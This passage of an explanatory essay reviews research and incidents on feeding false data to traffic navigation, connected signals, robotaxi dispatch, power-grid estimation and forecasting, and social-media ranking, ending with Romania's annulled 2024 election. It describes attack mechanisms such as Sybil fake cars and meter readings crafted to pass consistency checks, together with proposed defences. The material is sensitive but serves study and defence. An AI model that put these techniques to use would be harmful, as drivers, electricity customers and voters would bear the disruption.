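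On an empty road, one slow fake car was enough. The result held on 18 other roads in five US states and Canada. On a busier road the fake cars have to outvote the real ones, so the researchers mixed slow and fast fake cars to find out how Waze combined their speeds. Their best fit was

speed shown = (majority's speed × cars in majority + average speed × cars in minority) / all cars.

If three cars on a highway report 65 miles per hour and two report 10, the plain average is 43, and Waze's formula gives about 56. If three report 10 and two report 65, the formula gives about 19, far below the 40 at which Waze marked a highway as congested. Giving extra weight to the majority protects the map from a single broken phone, but it also lets anyone who can supply a majority control the speed Waze calculates.

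Waze's users can also report accidents, road closures and police. Wang and colleagues found that a false report lasted about 30 minutes unless two people in a row marked it as wrong. Fake accidents on Waze appeared on Google Maps about two minutes later without any check, but fake jams did not appear there.

The researchers tested only where no real Waze users were nearby, and they stopped twice when somebody approached. Their experiments showed that Waze's live map can be falsified, but not how many real drivers would have changed route.

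Simon Weckert, a Berlin artist, created a false traffic jam on Google Maps without software. In a performance he made public in February 2020, he pulled 99 second-hand smartphones through the streets in a handcart. According to Malwarebytes' *Google Maps* (2020), the service showed a severe jam where there was only a man with a cart. The phones were genuine and reported their true locations, but they were wrongly counted as 99 slow cars. A Google spokesperson responded that the company could tell cars from motorcycles in several countries but could not yet identify carts.

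In their 2022 paper *Sybil-Based Attacks on Google Maps or How to Forge the Image of City Life*, Cihan Eryonucu and Panos Papadimitratos of KTH, a Swedish technical university, showed that fake devices could distort Google Maps' traffic estimates without any phones on the roads concerned.

People have also lied to Waze for their own benefit. The Washington Post reported in 2016 that a resident of Takoma Park, Maryland, tired of commuters on his street, had posted false accidents and speed traps there at rush hour for about two weeks, until Waze blocked him. He wanted the same result that the researchers' fake jams would produce, but he had only one account, and people on the street could see that there was no accident.

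### What a false jam costs other drivers

Since jamming a real city to measure the effect would be unethical, Söderhäll and colleagues simulated 24 hours of traffic in Ingolstadt, a German city, with 187,500 vehicles, half of which used the simplified navigation service. They ran the same traffic with and without an attack 54 times, varying the roads, the time of day and the length of the attack.

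The fake cars were about 3 per cent of the service's users at the time, but 76 per cent of those on the targeted roads. According to the paper, they raised travel time by 20 per cent on average, counting only the drivers who avoided the targeted roads and only the part of each trip that changed. The average user of the service lost far less time.

Honest drivers were the main obstacle to the attack. On a road with no other users, only the apparent speed of the fake cars mattered, not their number. When there were other users, the attacker needed more fake cars, in one case 12 to divert a single driver from a group of three roads. But each driver who avoids a road because of the false traffic also stops reporting its true speed. Söderhäll and colleagues point out that an attack that diverts enough people can therefore continue with fewer fake cars.

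The effects also depended on the surrounding roads. Attacks on several main routes at once lengthened trips fairly predictably because drivers had few good alternatives, while attacks on a cluster of roads with easy detours had much more varied effects. During some attacks in the morning rush hour, the diverted drivers lost less time to congestion than they would have without the attack, which fits the two-road example. The simulated service did not check for fake cars and had no record of past traffic, so a commercial service might be harder to fool.

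### Ten false alerts in Chicago

*Traffic networks are vulnerable to disinformation attacks* (Waniek, Raman and colleagues, 2021) studies lies told directly to drivers, without involving a navigation service. One kind reports an accident or a closed road so that drivers avoid a place, and the other advertises a big sale so that they go there. False messages might similarly change when people use electricity.

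The researchers first asked people recruited online how likely they would be to act on such a message, on a scale from 0 to 10. Of 3,301 people who saw a text message about an accident, 89 per cent answered 6 or more. In separate surveys of 1,000 people each, the figure was 97 per cent for a "road closed" sign and 50 per cent for a shop sale. Survey answers are weak evidence of how people behave, especially when nothing is at stake, so the researchers tested a range of lower rates in their simulations.

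The simulation covered a day in Chicago with more than five million trips. The attacker chose the ten streets that lay on the largest number of shortest paths through the city, which requires only a map. If half the drivers believed the alerts, 9.3 per cent of trips became slower and 7.3 per cent became faster. With ten streets chosen at random, the shares were about 5.5 per cent each. If a quarter of drivers believed the alerts, about 1,100 trips took at least an hour longer. If three quarters did, the number rose to about 29,300, less than 0.6 per cent of the day's trips.

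Waniek and colleagues also confined the ten targets to the Loop, Chicago's business district. The effect was noticeable up to 2 km from the nearest target, but only at the highest rate of belief. A false sale at a downtown shop affected a smaller area. Even when a tenth of nearby drivers, about 20,000 vehicles, headed for the shop, almost no trips that stayed more than 1 km away were delayed.

The paper proves that choosing the most disruptive set of streets is NP-complete, so no known method can always find the best answer in a reasonable time as the road network grows, and most computer scientists believe that none exists. The problem is just as hard even if vehicles never get in one another's way. Finding the smallest number of streets that would cause a given amount of disruption is also hard to approximate closely. These results offer a city little protection, because they concern the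 worst case and the perfect attack, and the simple map-based method already did more harm than random choice.

The simulated drivers took the shortest route by distance and kept to it when they met a jam, because recalculating millions of routes would have taken too much computing. Real drivers would avoid some of the delays, so the simulation probably overstates the worst of them. A navigation service would steer drivers around the real jams that a false report caused, but its users might also follow the false report without deciding whether to believe it.

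### One false car at a traffic signal

Ordinary traffic signals run on fixed timings or respond to detectors buried in the road. Connected signals also receive messages from vehicles giving their position and speed. Huang, Feng and colleagues write that these messages provide much richer information than the detectors and so can help reduce waiting.

In *Exposing Congestion Attack on Emerging Connected Vehicle based Traffic Signal Control* (2018), Chen, Yin and colleagues examined a system that the US Department of Transportation had sponsored and tested at real junctions in Arizona and California. The system estimates when each approaching vehicle will reach the stop line, then searches for the order and length of green lights that minimises total delay, skipping any light that nobody is waiting for. In the tests, it reduced delay by 26.6 per cent.

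The researchers assumed that the attacker controls one vehicle's radio unit and makes it report a false position and speed. Every message carries a valid digital signature but, as with signed news posts, the signature proves only where the message came from.

One false car can disrupt a junction that often has well over 100 vehicles, because the roadside computer has only about five to seven seconds to plan and so, by default, plans just two stages of lights ahead. It first looks for plans that leave the fewest vehicles waiting beyond those two stages, then chooses the one with the least delay. A false car that appears to arrive late can therefore stretch a green light while other vehicles wait. In the worst case, one false car increased total delay by 68.1 per cent. If ordinary signals cause 100 minutes of delay at a junction, the new system reduces that to about 73, and the false car in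 that worst case raises it to 123.

Planning further ahead solves this problem, but only if nearly every vehicle sends messages. Until then, the system has to guess where the other vehicles are, and a false report can make it infer a long queue that does not exist. Chen and colleagues simulated a real junction, using an hour of traffic they filmed and counted there. The table shows how much the attack increased total delay.

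| Vehicles that send messages | Planning two stages ahead | Planning five stages ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 66.7% | 4.8% |
| 75% | 61.7% | 181.6% |
| 50% | 64.2% | 193.3% |
| 25% | 46.2% | 133.2% |

The large figures in the last column came from a real jam caused by the imaginary vehicles. The algorithm kept giving green time to a queue that was partly imaginary and cut green time for left turns to the minimum. Left-turning cars then overflowed their lane and blocked the cars going straight on. In one simulated run, 22 per cent of the vehicles that arrived on one road during the jam took over seven minutes for a trip that normally took half a minute. The queue would have taken time to clear even if the attacker had stopped.

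All this happened in simulation, on software that was then in small trials. The researchers expected a US rule requiring message equipment in new cars, but thought that even with the rule it would take 25 to 30 years for 95 per cent of vehicles to have it. The government withdrew the proposed rule in 2023, so the lower rows of the table are the realistic ones for connected signals in the United States.

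### Fifty robotaxis on a dead-end street

False demand can also move vehicles that have no driver to refuse the trip. One evening in July 2025, Riley Walz, a San Francisco software engineer, gathered 50 people at what he called the city's longest dead-end street, and they all ordered a driverless Waymo taxi at once. Bedigan (2025), in *Road to nowhere*, reports the account Walz published in October. Nobody got in, and the cars left after about ten minutes. Waymo charged each person a $5 no-show fee and eventually stopped all rides within two blocks until the morning.

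Walz called it a denial-of-service attack, after the practice of flooding a website with requests until it stops working. The fees were $5 each and totaled about $250. He said the few human drivers who came along laughed and drove around the cars. Waymo has not publicly confirmed the details, so, as with the airport log-offs, the evidence is not quite strong enough to call this a documented attack.

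Hong (2026), in *A San Francisco ‘tech prankster’ got 50 Waymos ordered onto the same street*, treats the prank as a warning about cybersecurity and notes that it happened despite California's rules on it. But better protection against hackers would not have helped. Real people, standing where they said they were, each placed a single order through the app without intending to ride, just as a spoofer places a valid order without wanting it filled. Walz compared the effect to the end of a big concert, and a dispatch system cannot easily tell the two apart until nobody gets into the cars.

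Whether or not the orders were honest, the dispatcher could have limited the damage by capping the number of cars it sent to a dead-end street or by asking passengers to walk to a wider road. Waymo instead stopped the pile-up by refusing service to everyone in the area, including people who really wanted a ride.

### Finding the fake cars

After Wang and colleagues reported their results, Waze changed its app to send locations only while the user was driving and to hide the start and end of each trip. These changes addressed another weakness the study had found, which let fake users follow real ones around a city, but they did little to stop fake cars from reporting a jam. Waze also required a text message to register an account, but an attacker can use disposable phone numbers.

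Söderhäll and colleagues wrote in 2025 that, as far as they knew, no commercial navigation service had adopted a way to prevent or detect fake devices. But services seldom publish their defences, and Waze blocked the Takoma Park resident, which suggests it was watching for at least some false reports.

Researchers have proposed several checks against fake devices. Eryonucu's *ARGUS* aims to stop them at registration, before they can report anything. Wang and colleagues suggested linking phones that come near each other. The service asks one phone to broadcast a random code over Wi-Fi and the other to repeat it. Real phones gradually collect links to many others. Scripts posing as phones have no physical presence, so they link only to one another and to whatever real phones the attacker carries around.

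In road tests at about 65 miles per hour, the exchange worked 98 per cent of the time at distances under 80 metres. The researchers then simulated 10,000 real users and 1,000 fake ones. If all the fakes were linked to the real users through one phone, the method ranked a fake user as more suspicious than a real one over 98 per cent of the time. To reduce that to 50 per cent, the attacker had to drive at least 500 real phones around in traffic. The links in the simulation followed a mathematical model of how people meet, so the figures for a real city could differ.

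This check would make it expensive to create a thousand ghost riders, but Weckert's 99 phones would pass it. To catch them, a service would have to notice that they moved together, although phones on a bus do too. A genuine phone can also report a false location if a radio imitates the satellite signals it uses to calculate its position. Raponi, Sciancalepore and colleagues (2020) list cheap programmable radios, which can do this, among the technologies that have made what they call "road traffic poisoning" possible.

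Ignoring conflicting reports does not solve the problem either. Wang and colleagues note that an attacker could then hide conditions on any road from the service by sending reports that contradict the honest ones.

Defences are harder to defeat when they rely on evidence the attacker does not control. Chen and colleagues recommend comparing vehicles' messages with the detectors that many junctions already have under the stop line. If a message reports that a car has crossed the line but the detector registered nothing, the report is false. Shen, Wan and colleagues develop this approach in *Detecting Data Spoofing in Connected Vehicle based Intelligent Traffic Signal Control*, using roadside sensors together with rules that real traffic has to obey. However, a stop-line detector provides little evidence about a car reported to be 200 metres away, and most ordinary roads have no sensors that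 a navigation company could consult.

A service can also limit the harm from a lie it fails to detect. Söderhäll and colleagues suggest that it should predict where diverted drivers will go. In the two-road example with the ten-minute lie, a service that used only current speeds would estimate 27.5 minutes on A and 17.5 on B, and would send everyone to B, where the trip would then take 25 minutes. A service that allowed for the extra traffic would reach the 250/750 split, with an average trip of 20 minutes.

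A cap on diversions helps more. If the service moves no more than a third of A's 750 drivers because of unconfirmed reports, at least 500 stay on A however large the lie is. The average trip then never exceeds 17.5 minutes, the same as with no attack.

When the delay is real, the cap can leave some drivers worse off. If A really is ten minutes slower, 500 drivers spend 25 minutes on A while the 500 on B take 20. The average is 22.5 minutes, the same as without the cap, because B would have filled up. The cap makes the average worse only if the real delay is longer than 15 minutes. Without the cap, everyone would then take B and arrive in 25 minutes, but the cap keeps 500 drivers on A. If A is closed, the cap strands them. The service would need a way to confirm a serious blockage quickly, for example from road authorities or from several drivers whose accounts have a long history. Until it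 did, it would leave some users in a jam that had already been reported.

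## False data and induced demand in power grids

A power grid has little room for error because it can store only a little of its electricity, so supply has to match demand from second to second. When people use more power than the generators supply, the generators slow down and the frequency of the current drops below its normal value, which is 60 hertz (cycles per second) in North America and 50 in most other places. Running at the wrong speed damages generators, so they disconnect themselves if the frequency strays too far.

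### Estimating, forecasting and scheduling

Grid operators rely on algorithms for three jobs. State estimation uses meter readings to work out the voltages and power flows across the grid. Load forecasting predicts demand, usually hour by hour for the next day. Unit commitment then picks the cheapest set of power stations that can meet the forecast, early enough for them to start up.

In power grids, machine learning is most established in forecasting. *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Applications in Modern Power Systems* describes demand forecasting with neural networks as one of the field's earliest uses of machine learning. Zheng's presentation for New England's grid operator, *AI in Grid Operations and Planning*, calls forecasting the most successful application. Verdict reports that Hydro-Québec, a Canadian utility, began using deep neural networks for forecasting in October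 2023.

The other two jobs still seem to depend mainly on conventional equations. Tuohy's *AI for Transmission Operations and Planning* (2025) presents neural networks that learn to estimate a grid's state from snapshots made by ordinary state estimation. A network trained this way would presumably copy any error in the snapshots. For scheduling, a webcast by EPRI (2026), a US research institute for the power industry, included a research challenge on machine learning. *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025), a white paper from ERCOT, which operates most of the Texas grid, describes the technology as a source of recommendations for human operators, who make the decisions. California's grid operator has been testing a language model, but only to help with requests for planned maintenance (Abdul-Rahman and Gopinathan, *Exploring AI to support smarter grid management*).

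### Meters that agree on a false reading

Meters can fail, so operators check whether the meters' readings agree. Suppose two meters measure the flow on one line, each with a typical error of 1 unit. The best estimate of the flow is the average of the readings. The standard check squares the gap between each reading and the estimate, adds up the squares, and raises an alarm if the total exceeds a threshold. With two meters, a threshold of 3.84 gives a false alarm 5 per cent of the time. With three, the threshold for the same false alarm rate is 5.99.

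| Readings | Estimate | Sum of squared gaps | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100, 100 | 100 | 0 | Passes |
| 110, 100 | 105 | 50 | Alarm |
| 110, 110 | 110 | 0 | Passes |
| 110, 110, 100 | 106.7 | 66.7 | Alarm |

Raising one reading to 110 produces an obvious mismatch, but raising both produces none. Liu, Ning and Reiter (2009), in *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids*, proved that the same thing can happen across a whole grid. Known equations link the state of the grid to the reading that each meter should show. If the false readings are what the meters would show in some other possible state, the estimate moves to that state, and the expected readings move by the same amount as the false ones. The two shifts cancel:

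(readings + shift) − (expected readings + shift) = readings − expected readings.

The attack doesn't change the gaps between the meter readings and the estimate, so the check passes if it would have passed on the original readings. In a standard test grid with 300 connection points and 1,122 meters, changing the readings of ten meters was usually enough to introduce a chosen error in one part of the estimate.

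This is a system-level attack, because the estimate would be correct if the readings were true. It is much harder than posting a false headline. Liu and colleagues point out that the attacker must know the grid's configuration, which is not easy to find out, and must change the readings before the operator uses them. The proof applies to a simplified, linear model of power flow, which engineers often use because the full equations take much longer to solve.

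The operator uses the estimate to decide which generators to run. If the line in the example can safely carry 105, a false reading of 110 could make the operator shift production to more expensive power stations unnecessarily. A falsely low reading could hide a real overload.

Extra meters help only if the attacker cannot reach them and the operator knows which ones to trust. In the last row of the table, a third meter gives a correct reading, which sets off the alarm. But a common way of cleaning the data is to remove the reading furthest from the estimate, which here is the correct one. The two remaining readings are false but agree perfectly, much as fake cars on Waze could override the real ones if they were in the majority.

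Bad data can also cause trouble without an attacker. In August 2003 a blackout cut power to about 50 million people in the United States and Canada. The joint task force that investigated it found that inaccurate data had made one regional coordinator's state estimation ineffective for most of the afternoon.

### A few degrees on the weather forecast

Electricity demand depends heavily on the weather, and grid operators often get temperature forecasts from outside services. Chen, Tan and Zhang (2019), in *Exploiting Vulnerabilities of Load Forecasting Through Adversarial Attacks*, tested an attack that changes only those temperatures. They trained three kinds of neural network to forecast Switzerland's demand from past demand, the calendar and the weather. They changed each temperature by at most 4°F (about 2.2°C), so the altered temperatures still looked plausible. The table shows the average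 forecast error.

| Forecasting model | Honest temperatures | Attacker has past data | Attacker can query the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feed-forward network | 1.68% | 12.72% | 13.09% |
| Recurrent network | 1.58% | 9.82% | 11.68% |
| Long short-term memory network | 1.51% | 9.04% | 11.87% |

The attacker did not know the model's internal settings in either case. However, the attacker with past data had exactly the data used to train the forecaster, and Chen and colleagues expect that a smaller or different set could make the attack less effective.

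Changing the temperature by 1°F moved the forecast by over 500 megawatts in some hours, when total demand was between 6,500 and 9,500 megawatts. Real demand almost certainly doesn't respond that strongly to one degree, so the forecast would have been wrong even if the altered temperatures had been true. The attack therefore partly exploits a flaw in the model.

Chen and colleagues then fed the forecasts into a simulated power system with seven generators. When the attacker raised the forecast, the operator switched on more generators than it needed. On some days the extra cost was four to five times the normal hourly cost of about $72,000. This seems to be the total for the day. If so, it raised the day's cost by roughly a fifth.

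Lowering the forecast was more dangerous. The simulated operator kept a reserve of 3 per cent of forecast demand, which is enough to cover an error of 1.5 per cent but not one of 10. If demand will reach 9,500 megawatts and the attacker lowers the forecast to 8,500, the operator prepares for 8,755 including the reserve, and falls 745 short unless the generators it chose happen to be larger than necessary. Over 70 days, the operator had to cut off some customers on 19 or 22 days, depending on the method of attack. On 63 or 60 days respectively, the running generators could not raise their output as fast as demand rose. There are no matching counts for honest forecasts, so some of these failures to keep up might have happened without an attack.

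The simulation also commits the operator to generators chosen a day ahead. Real operators update their forecasts during the day, and can often start some generators quickly or buy power from neighbouring grids, which gives them many hours to correct a false forecast. People can also step in. Verdict reports that an operator had to intervene during a heatwave in May 2024, when an older Hydro-Québec model wrongly predicted that demand would fall as usual.

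*Availability Adversarial Attack and Countermeasures for Deep Learning-based Load Forecasting* (2023) studies an attacker who makes some of the data unavailable to the forecaster instead of falsifying it. The paper's countermeasure is adversarial training, which trains the model on attacked examples. This should help when a model overreacts to small changes. It helps less against a plausible forecast of a heatwave that will not happen, because a good model should respond to such a forecast. Comparing several weather services would catch a change to one of them, although many services start from the same few public weather models.

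### Appliances that switch on together

Demand forecasts assume that people will use electricity much as they did in similar conditions before. *BlackIoT* (Soltan, Mittal and Poor, 2018) studies an attacker who breaks that assumption by taking over internet-connected appliances, such as air conditioners and water heaters, and switching them on at the same moment. As with the fifty Waymo taxis ordered by people who didn't want a ride, nobody wants the power, but the extra demand is real and the grid's automatic controls respond to it correctly.

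In a simulation of a small standard model based on the grid of the western United States, a sudden 30 per cent rise in demand lowered the frequency so far that every generator disconnected. In a simulation of the Polish grid at its summer peak in 2008, a rise of only 1 per cent overloaded some lines. When a line disconnects, its power shifts to other lines, which may overload in turn. This cascade disconnected 263 lines and cut off 86 per cent of demand. Causing the 1 per cent rise would take about 210,000 air conditioners, or one for every 67 Polish households.

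The third kind of damage was financial. A 5 per cent rise in demand at peak hours increased the cost of generating power by 20 per cent, because the operator had to use expensive reserve generators. Soltan and colleagues note that the owner of those generators would profit, which gives someone a reason to attack a grid without causing a blackout.

### What existing protections prevent

A year later, Huang, Cardenas and Baldick (2019), in *Not Everything is Dark and Gloomy*, replied that the earlier simulations had left out much of the equipment that protects real grids, most importantly automatic load shedding. Under the Texas rules, which they used, the grid disconnects 5 per cent of demand when the frequency falls to 59.3 hertz, a total of 15 per cent at 58.9 and 25 per cent at 58.3. Operators choose in advance which customers to disconnect, and they spare hospitals. A generator stays connected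 for nine minutes at 59.4 hertz, so load shedding normally acts before generators disconnect.

They tested this on the small western model with a 15 per cent rise in demand. Without load shedding, all three generators disconnected. Load shedding cut off 15 per cent of demand but kept every generator and line in service.

Huang and colleagues then simulated a real North American regional grid with more than 5,000 connection points, which they may not name.

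| Sudden change in demand | Air conditioners needed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1% rise | 822,000 | Frequency falls to about 59.9 hertz and no protection acts |
| 10% rise | Over 8 million | 5% of demand disconnected, no new line overloads |
| 30% rise | 24 million | Up to 25% of demand disconnected, regions running at different frequencies |
| 30% fall | 24 million | 25% of generation disconnected, frequency returns to near 60 hertz |

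None of these cases ended in a general blackout, but the 10 per cent rise would still cut off about 4,100 megawatts of customer demand. The 30 per cent rise split the grid into regions more vulnerable to the next problem.

The number of appliances differs between the papers because the grids differ in size. A 30 per cent rise in demand required about 90,000 air conditioners in the small western model and 24 million in the regional grid. According to Huang and colleagues, the other main differences are in how the simulations treat protection.

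| Assumption | Soltan and colleagues | Huang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic load shedding | Left out | Included |
| Overloaded line | Disconnects at once | Disconnects after a delay, which is shorter for a larger overload |
| Frequency and line failures | Simulated separately, on different grids | Simulated together, on one grid |

The two papers disagree most about the 1 per cent rise in demand. Huang and colleagues were surprised that such a small change could bring down a grid, because operators must be able to lose any single large component without a failure. The Texas grid keeps at least 2,700 megawatts in reserve in case two nuclear units stop at once, while 1 per cent of its peak demand at the time was about 700 megawatts. Huang and colleagues conclude that the simulated Polish grid did not meet the single-component standard. Their argument seems the better one for a rise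 spread over a whole grid, but it does not show that every real grid always meets the standard.

The simulations by Huang and colleagues may understate the danger of overloaded lines. The simulated protective switches act only when the current exceeds twice a line's limit, so a line at 1.9 times its limit would stay in service indefinitely. In reality it would heat up and sag, and it might touch a tree. Sagging lines that touched trees helped start the 2003 blackout. Huang and colleagues also assume that all the protections work, though they acknowledge that some past blackouts began with a misconfigured device. Their simulations cover the first moments after an attack, and restoring power to disconnected customers would take much longer.

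In the later *MaDIoT 2.0*, Shekari, Cardenas and Beyah (2022) agree that attacks spread evenly over a grid rarely succeed. However, they found that an attacker who knew more about the grid and its current condition succeeded far more often, with fewer appliances. The dispute has therefore narrowed to what an attacker could plausibly find out. In their simulations, a change to the load-shedding rules reduced the attacker's success rate. That change would do little against the financial attack, because load shedding responds to falling frequency rather than high prices.

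### A fake discount in London

An attacker could also raise demand without hijacking anything, by persuading people to use more electricity at the wrong time. Raman, AlShebli and colleagues (2020) simulated this for Greater London in *How weaponizing disinformation can bring down a city's power grid*. The attacker sends a false offer of cheap electricity during the evening peak. People with electric cars matter most because they can easily move a lot of demand to another hour. Several of the same researchers later tested false traffic alerts in Chicago, with much milder results.

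In London, the failures happen on the local lines that serve neighbourhoods. Suppose a line serves 1,000 homes that together use 2,000 kilowatts at peak, and it can carry 10 per cent more. A home car charger commonly draws about 7 kilowatts, so 29 extra cars charging at once would overload the line. With 20 per cent spare capacity, it would take 58 cars.

The simulation shows how much this spare capacity matters. With 20 per cent of households owning an electric car and 17 per cent of people acting on the message, the share of customers who lost power was:

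| Spare capacity on each line | Customers without power |
|---|---|
| 10% | 35.4% |
| 15% | 5.9% |
| 20% | 1.4% |

To estimate how many people would act on the message, Raman and colleagues showed a version of it to 5,124 people recruited online. They asked how likely each person was, on a scale from 0 to 10, to change their electricity use and to forward the message. People often overstate their intentions, so they tried three ways of converting the answers into behaviour. A 5 became a 50 per cent chance of acting in the least cautious conversion and 12.5 per cent in the most cautious. If the attacker first reached 30 per cent of the population, between 9.4 and 26.8 per cent acted on the message, and the resulting blackout affected between 5.6 and 100 per cent of residents. Such a wide range gives little idea of what would really happen, and both ends assume a heavily loaded grid.

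The London result is consistent with the 2019 reply because the two concern different parts of the system. Huang and colleagues studied the high-voltage transmission network, where power can take another route if a line fails. Local networks mostly have no second route, and their operators do not have to meet the same standard. Soltan and colleagues left local networks out because they expected a widely spread rise in demand to have no significant effect there, but Raman and colleagues found one. A failed local line blacks out only a neighbourhood, but many lines can fail on the same evening.

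The outcome also depended on whether the network's capacity had grown with the number of electric cars. In a simulated 2025 with no improvements to the network since 2020, the whole city lost power if only 5 per cent of people acted on the message. If the city had already built the capacity it would need in 2030, fewer than 20 per cent of residents lost power even when everybody acted on the message.

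### Break-ins and false schedules

Nobody is publicly known to have caused a power cut by feeding false data into a grid's state estimation or demand forecasting, or by switching on hijacked appliances. The evidence for those attacks comes from theory and simulation.

In the best-known attacks on power grids, the attackers took over the controls, so they had no need to mislead an algorithm. In December 2015, as Huang and colleagues recount, intruders broke into the control systems of three regional electricity companies in Ukraine and disconnected 30 substations for three hours. About 225,000 customers lost power. A year later, another intrusion cut power to part of Kyiv for over an hour.

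The closest documented cases of deception were for financial gain. In 2000 Enron, a US energy trading company, submitted false schedules to the operator of California's grid. In a scheme its traders called Death Star, Enron collected payments for relieving congestion without moving any electricity. The payment system treated the schedules as evidence of real power flows, so this was a system-level attack. In October 2002 Timothy Belden, who ran Enron's West Coast trading desk, pleaded guilty to conspiracy to commit wire fraud. In 2013 JPMorgan paid $410 million to settle claims by the US energy regulator that its bidding had triggered excessive payments from grid operators in California and the Midwest.

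### Paying for spare capacity

Operators can prepare for a sudden rise in demand by running the grid further from its limits. *Protecting the Grid against MAD Attacks*, a follow-up to *BlackIoT*, develops this idea with a method that sets each generator's output so that no line would overload immediately after an attack. Route Fifty (2019) reports a test on a standard model of the New England grid, in which protection against a 9 per cent rise in demand increased operating costs by about 6 per cent.

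For a grid that spends $72,000 an hour, like the simulated Swiss one, 6 per cent is about $38 million a year, whether or not anyone attacks. That expense is hard to justify for a threat with no confirmed case. An official at the US National Renewable Energy Laboratory told government auditors in 2019 that such attacks were unlikely but could become more likely, according to Route Fifty.

The follow-up paper also offers a less demanding approach. If lines can tolerate a brief overload, the operator can allow some overloads, provided it has checked beforehand that it could clear them quickly by adjusting the generators. This approach relies on Huang and colleagues' objection to the original simulations, that an overloaded line does not usually fail at once.

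## Fake popularity and planted pages in rankings and AI answers

Faking demand for a video or song takes little more than accounts, and one person can run thousands of them, whereas faking demand for electricity takes real appliances that draw power. The target is usually a ranking system, the program that determines what people see first in a feed, chart or list of search results.

### How a few likes become an audience

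A platform has too many videos to watch and judge, so it uses what people do as evidence of what they want. For each user and video, a typical system predicts how likely the user is to watch to the end, like, comment or share. It adds up these predictions, giving each a weight, and puts the videos with the highest totals at the top of the feed. A new video has no record, so the system shows it to a small group first and widens the audience if they respond well.

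Suppose a platform shows each new video to 500 people, and then to 5,000 more if at least 10 per cent of the views led to a like. A video that 8 per cent of viewers like gets 40 likes and is not shown to the larger group. If an attacker uses 20 fake accounts to watch and like it, the video has 60 likes from 520 views, or 11.5 per cent, and the platform shows it to 5,000 more people. An investigator who checked all 5,520 viewers would find 99.6 per cent of them genuine, although nine tenths of those people saw the video only because of the fake likes.

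The attacker has gained exposure for the video, but still only 8 per cent of the new viewers like it. To pass another 10 per cent test, the attacker would need 103 more fake accounts. Faking engagement therefore takes the fewest fake accounts at the start, and works best for material that was already close to succeeding.

Early votes can also change what people think. In 2013 Lev Muchnik, Sinan Aral and Sean Taylor reported in Science that they had given randomly chosen comments on a live news website one positive vote each. The next reader was 32 per cent more likely to vote for the comment, and final scores were 25 per cent higher on average. Because the researchers chose the comments at random, the extra vote must have caused the difference. Negative votes had no such lasting effect, because later readers corrected them.

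### The Romanian presidential election of 2024

On 24 November 2024 Călin Georgescu, a far-right independent, won the first round of Romania's presidential election with 22.94 per cent of the vote. Polls had put him below 1 per cent at the start of the month and at 10.6 per cent in the last days before the vote. In early December President Klaus Iohannis declassified notes from the security agencies, and on 6 December the Constitutional Court annulled the election.

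The Romanian Intelligence Service's *Note No. 1 to the Romanian Supreme Council for National Defense* (2024) contains the most detailed claims about TikTok. The agency described 25,000 accounts that became very active two weeks before the vote, including 797 that dated from 2016 and had done almost nothing until 11 November. Every account had its own internet address, which the agency took as a sign that the organisers were hiding a network. But 25,000 separate supporters would have separate addresses too, so the addresses don't show whether the accounts were a disguised network or a real following.

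Supporters coordinated through a channel on Telegram, a messaging app, where they learned which videos to share, which hashtags and emoji to add, and how to alter a clip so that TikTok would treat it as original. The channel had 1,088 subscribers on the day of the vote. TikTok told the authorities that 1,183 accounts had put one campaign hashtag on all their videos. Of those, 76 existed only to promote Georgescu, and most of the rest belonged to real volunteers. Like protesters who file genuine complaints on the same day, these volunteers coordinated without lying about how many they were.

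Georgescu declared that he had spent nothing on his campaign. According to the agency, one TikTok user had donated over €1 million on the platform. TikTok confirmed that accounts promoting Georgescu received $381,000 in the month before the vote. A South African company had also offered influencers €1,000 each to share a clip.

*The Great Data Standoff* (2025), a paper on researchers' access to platform data, describes three channels suggested by early evidence. Coordinated accounts created fake engagement, which triggered TikTok's search recommendations. Influencers ran an undisclosed campaign about an ideal candidate without naming one. Supporters sent virtual gifts during livestreams to amplify political content. The influencer campaign may not have been meant to help Georgescu. Snoop, a Romanian investigative outlet, reported in December 2024 that the National Liberal Party, which had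 its own candidate, had paid for it.

### What TikTok found afterwards

DFRLab's *Rise of unknown Romanian presidential candidate* (2024) points out that the agencies had given no concrete evidence for their claims about the payments or about foreign-backed cyberattacks on election systems. TikTok (2024) provided better evidence of fake accounts in a series of updates listing the covert networks it had removed.

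| Where the network operated | Accounts | Followers | Whom it promoted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Romania | 78 | 1,781 | Georgescu |
| Romania | 12 | 1,704 | Mircea Geoană, an independent |
| Romania | 21 | 123 | Nicolae Ciucă and the National Liberal Party |
| Turkey | 4,453 | 8,841 | Mainly AUR, a nationalist party, and to a smaller extent Georgescu |

TikTok later banned another 22,764 accounts that it linked to the Turkish network, bringing the total to 27,217. They had posted comments rather than videos and had about three followers each. TikTok does not know who paid a fake-engagement company to post the comments.

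The official case for the annulment now relies heavily on these 27,000 accounts. Nicușor Dan, who won the rerun in May 2025, said the court annulled the 2024 election because of undeclared spending, unmarked campaign material and the manipulation of social media. Digi24's *Nicușor Dan explică de ce a anulat CCR alegerile prezidențiale în 2024* reports that he admitted nobody could have analysed the manipulation in the 24 hours the judges had, and that they relied on serious indications. He says TikTok's 27,000 accounts have since confirmed those indications.

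The accounts confirm that somebody bought fake engagement during the election. They are weaker evidence about Georgescu, because the network mainly promoted a party whose candidate was running against him. Fake comments can raise a video's score even when the accounts posting them have no followers, so the network may still have helped him somewhat. Only 78 accounts mainly promoted him, compared with the 25,000 in the intelligence note, and nobody has publicly shown how many of those 25,000 were fake.

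Russia's role is also disputed. HotNews.ro's *Nicușor Dan a publicat raportul despre anularea alegerilor din România* describes an official analysis, which Dan presented to European leaders in October 2025, that blamed Russia for a broad campaign against Romania and alleged links between Russia and Georgescu's main associates. Dan says the evidence of Russian influence is very strong, but that this was not why the court annulled the election. The full report he promised during the 2025 campaign was still unpublished a year and a half later, according to HotNews.ro's *Nicușor Dan*. Adevărul's *Nicușor Dan, (dez)informarea și de ce s-au anulat alegerile* (2026) notes that VIGINUM, the French agency that tracks foreign digital interference, regarded the sponsor's identity as the main open problem. The Brussels Signal opinion article *Zero evidence* (2025) argues that the declassified documents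 contain nothing to support talk of a Russian attack.

### Whether the campaign changed the result

Nobody has shown that votes were falsified, so the manipulation's effect on the result depends on how many people voted for Georgescu because manipulated rankings had shown him to them. He finished about 350,000 votes ahead of Marcel Ciolacu, the prime minister, who came third and missed the runoff. The manipulation put Georgescu in the runoff if it won him at least one in six of his 2.1 million votes from people who would otherwise have stayed at home or chosen a minor candidate.

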